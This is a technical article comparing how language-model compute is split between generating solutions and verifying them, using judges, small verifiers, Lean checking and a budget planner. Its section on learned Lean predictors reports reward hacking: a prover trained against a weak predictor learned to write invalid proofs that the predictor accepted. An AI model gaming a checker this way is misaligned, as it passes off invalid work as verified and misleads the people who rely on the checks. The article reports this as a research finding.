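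Each judge call also uses computation that could have paid for a new attempt. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses on an equal budget. The same model, or a version of it trained to judge, wrote both the solutions and the judgements. For S solutions with V written judgements of each, they count the cost as

$$C = S\,(1+\lambda V),$$

where λ is the length of a judgement relative to a solution. Their trained judges had λ = 2, so a solution with 32 judgements cost as much as 65 solutions without any.

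Earlier comparisons counted only solutions, which made verification look efficient. Llama 3.1 8B with 32 judgements per solution matched a majority vote that used four times as many solutions. When Singhi's group also counted the judgements, verification needed eight times as much computation as the vote.

| Solver and judge | Problems | Compute to match the vote | Gain over the best vote |
|---|---|---|---|
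| Llama 3.1 8B, trained judge | MATH | 8 times | 3.8%, at 128 times the compute |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained judge | MATH | 64 times | 5.4%, at 512 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained judge | AIME 2024 | 16 times | almost double, at 256 times |
| QwQ-32B, untrained judge | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5%, at 16 times |

Judging solutions is worthwhile only after the accuracy of majority voting has levelled off, which for Llama on MATH happened at around 128 solutions. It helps most on hard problems, where the correct answer is seldom the most common one. On the hardest level of MATH, the trained Llama judge improved on majority voting by up to 30 per cent in relative terms. An untrained judge needed up to 16 times as much computation as the trained one to reach the same accuracy.

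Singhi and colleagues fitted curves to the best split between generating solutions and judging them, for compute budgets $C$ large enough for judging. The number of solutions should grow as $C^{0.57}$ and the number of judgements per solution as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the budget, a user should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and judge each one about 2.5 times as often.

Their comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage, because the system submitted the solution with the highest average score and ignored how many other solutions reached the same answer. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, combined the score with the number of matching answers and used a checker that needs much less compute. Their 1.5-billion-parameter verifier processes each solution once and returns a number without generating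 text. The solver, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, produced 32 solutions per problem.

| Selection method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 67.0% | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Vote weighted by score | 85.6% | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Average score with a penalty for rare answers | 85.5% | 69.1% | 65.6% |

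The last method gives each answer the average score of the solutions that reach it, minus

$$\frac{0.5\,\ln N}{n+1},$$

where n is the number of those solutions. With 32 solutions, a lone answer that scores 0.95 drops to 0.08, while an answer shared by 15 solutions with an average of 0.60 drops only to 0.49 and wins. On the two AIME sets, the verifier picks worse answers than the vote when it decides alone, but it improves the vote when the system combines them. The gain on AIME 2025 is less than one problem in 30, though the combined methods also came out ahead on the other three benchmarks in the study.

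Scoring all 32 solutions added 2 per cent to the compute used to generate them. Having a 32-billion-parameter judge write one judgement of each took over 50 per cent more compute than generating them, or about 76 times as much as scoring them. The scores gave better results up to a total budget equal to the compute for generating roughly 35 solutions. Above that, two written judgements per solution did better.

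The 2 per cent figure depends on the solver being about 20 times the size of the verifier. For a 7-billion-parameter solver that writes equally long solutions, the same verifier would add about 10 per cent. That is still a small addition, and the verifier's weights would fit in three gigabytes of memory.

### The price of running a check

A written judgement usually takes more compute than any other kind of check. In the T1 experiments, Llama 3.2 1B's eight judgements of each MATH500 solution took about 62 times as many tokens as the solution.

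Tests run on the CPU, which is often idle while the GPU generates text. Iyengar counts a test run as using no compute and a judge call as using as much as one new attempt. Treating test runs this way is reasonable for short programs, but large software projects may have test suites that run for minutes.

Lean also runs on the CPU, and while a simple check takes a fraction of a second, some proofs take much longer. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) ran 64 Lean processes in parallel on proofs by three provers of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Together the processes checked 0.835 proofs a second, so each check occupied a process for up to 77 seconds on average. On another set of proofs, the figure was about 11 seconds.

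Time limits cause false rejections. During training with a limit of 60 seconds, 870 proofs timed out. With ten minutes for each proof, the checker reached a verdict on 797 of them, and 58 per cent of those were valid. For a small prover that rarely finds a proof, a longer limit may help more than another batch of attempts.

To avoid the wait, Milikic's group trained models that run on a graphics processor to predict Lean's verdict. An 8-billion-parameter model first gives a one-word verdict. If it accepts the proof, a 4-billion-parameter model rewrites the proof with the goals and error messages it predicts Lean would produce, and the system accepts the proof if there are no predicted errors. This combination agreed with Lean on 87.8 per cent of 68,932 proofs. It checked 3.5 proofs a second on one H100, about four times as many as the 64 Lean processes.

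Replacing Lean with the predictor as the final verifier would lose most of Lean's value. The predictor accepts 97 per cent of valid proofs, but its overall accuracy implies that it also accepts about 19 per cent of invalid ones. For a prover that succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts, the precision ceiling would be about 10 per cent. The predictor is more useful for choosing which proofs Lean checks first. On ProofNet, for theorems with at least one valid proof among the candidates, the first proof in the predicted order was valid 57 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in random order. Lean still determines whether a proof is valid, so a wrong prediction only wastes time.

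The predictions also save time in training. Milikic and colleagues used them for proofs that Lean had not finished checking, which shortened each training step by 31 per cent. The resulting 8-billion-parameter prover solved 62.2 per cent of MiniF2F in one attempt, compared with 62.4 per cent after training with Lean alone. But the predictor's false acceptance rate rose from 18 to 29 per cent during training. With the weakest predictor they tried, the rate reached 99.6 per cent, as the prover learned to write invalid proofs that the predictor accepted.

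None of this is likely to help someone with one GPU and an idle CPU, because the learned predictor would compete with the prover for the GPU, while Lean would run on the CPU. Milikic's group worked on a shared cluster with few CPUs, and they expect smaller gains where CPUs are plentiful.

### Planning from a labelled pilot

No fixed division between solving and checking suits every task. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proposes a planner called SPLIT, which starts from a set of questions with 8 to 64 graded attempts at each. From these it estimates how difficulty varies, how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers, and how strongly errors overlap. It then uses the success formula to predict the result of every combination of models, attempts and judge calls that fits the compute budget, and picks the best.

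The table shows how many percentage points each rule fell below the best allocation in hindsight on questions outside the pilot. The verifiers are the real judges from the Weaver data, and the compute budgets are equivalent to 16 to 1,024 attempts.

| Rule | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Always one judge call per answer | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine judge calls per answer | 1.69 | 3.84 |
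| Singhi's growth rates | 0.05 | 1.20 |

On GPQA, nine checking calls beat one when the number of answers is fixed. But when a call uses as much compute as an attempt, always making nine calls is the worst rule, because at small compute budgets it leaves too few answers to choose from.

In an extreme case, a software agent's success fell from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent when a judge filtered its single attempts. SPLIT uses no filter with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. Across all these budgets, SPLIT came within 0.33 points of the best choice, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 lost 2.62 points.

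Small models gain most when the budget is tight. In a test on MATH with a simulated verifier, the budget covered four attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama. One attempt by the 70-billion-parameter version needed about twice that budget, so always using the strongest model produced no answers. SPLIT drew three attempts from the small model and solved 36 per cent of the problems.

The planner only has to rank the options, so its predicted success rates don't have to be accurate. On MATH, its largest errors averaged 11 points, but its choices lowered the score by only half a point. However, Iyengar's pilots used half of each benchmark, which meant 250 labelled problems for MATH500 and 323 for GPQA. He also reports results for several versions of SPLIT, and the best version varies by task.

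### What to measure before buying more samples

A simpler pilot with questions from the intended task can show how much better selection could help. Suppose a small model makes 32 attempts at each of 100 questions with known answers. On 30 questions no attempt is correct, and a majority vote gets 50 right. Better selection can gain at most 20 questions, and fewer if some of the correct answers are guesses. The 30 questions with no correct attempt need more attempts or a better model. The same data can be used to compute coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt, at 8, 16 and 32 attempts. This shows whether more attempts are still finding new solutions.

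The next step is to measure how often the planned check accepts the model's own correct answers on each question, and how often it accepts its wrong ones. These two rates and the model's solve rate give the precision ceiling. If the ceiling is close to the current success rate, more samples will barely raise that rate. The user has to repeat the measurement after changing the model.

Before adding repeated judgements or a second checker, it helps to count how many of the wrong answers that pass one check also pass another. If nearly all do, the second check takes time and adds little information. Timing one attempt and one check on the machine that will run them shows how many more attempts could be made in the time each check takes. The fair comparison for a system with checking is a plain majority vote that spends the same total time on attempts alone.

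A pilot of 100 questions can reveal a large loss but can't reliably show which of two methods is slightly better. If the methods disagree on ten questions and one method is right on seven of them and the other on three, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.
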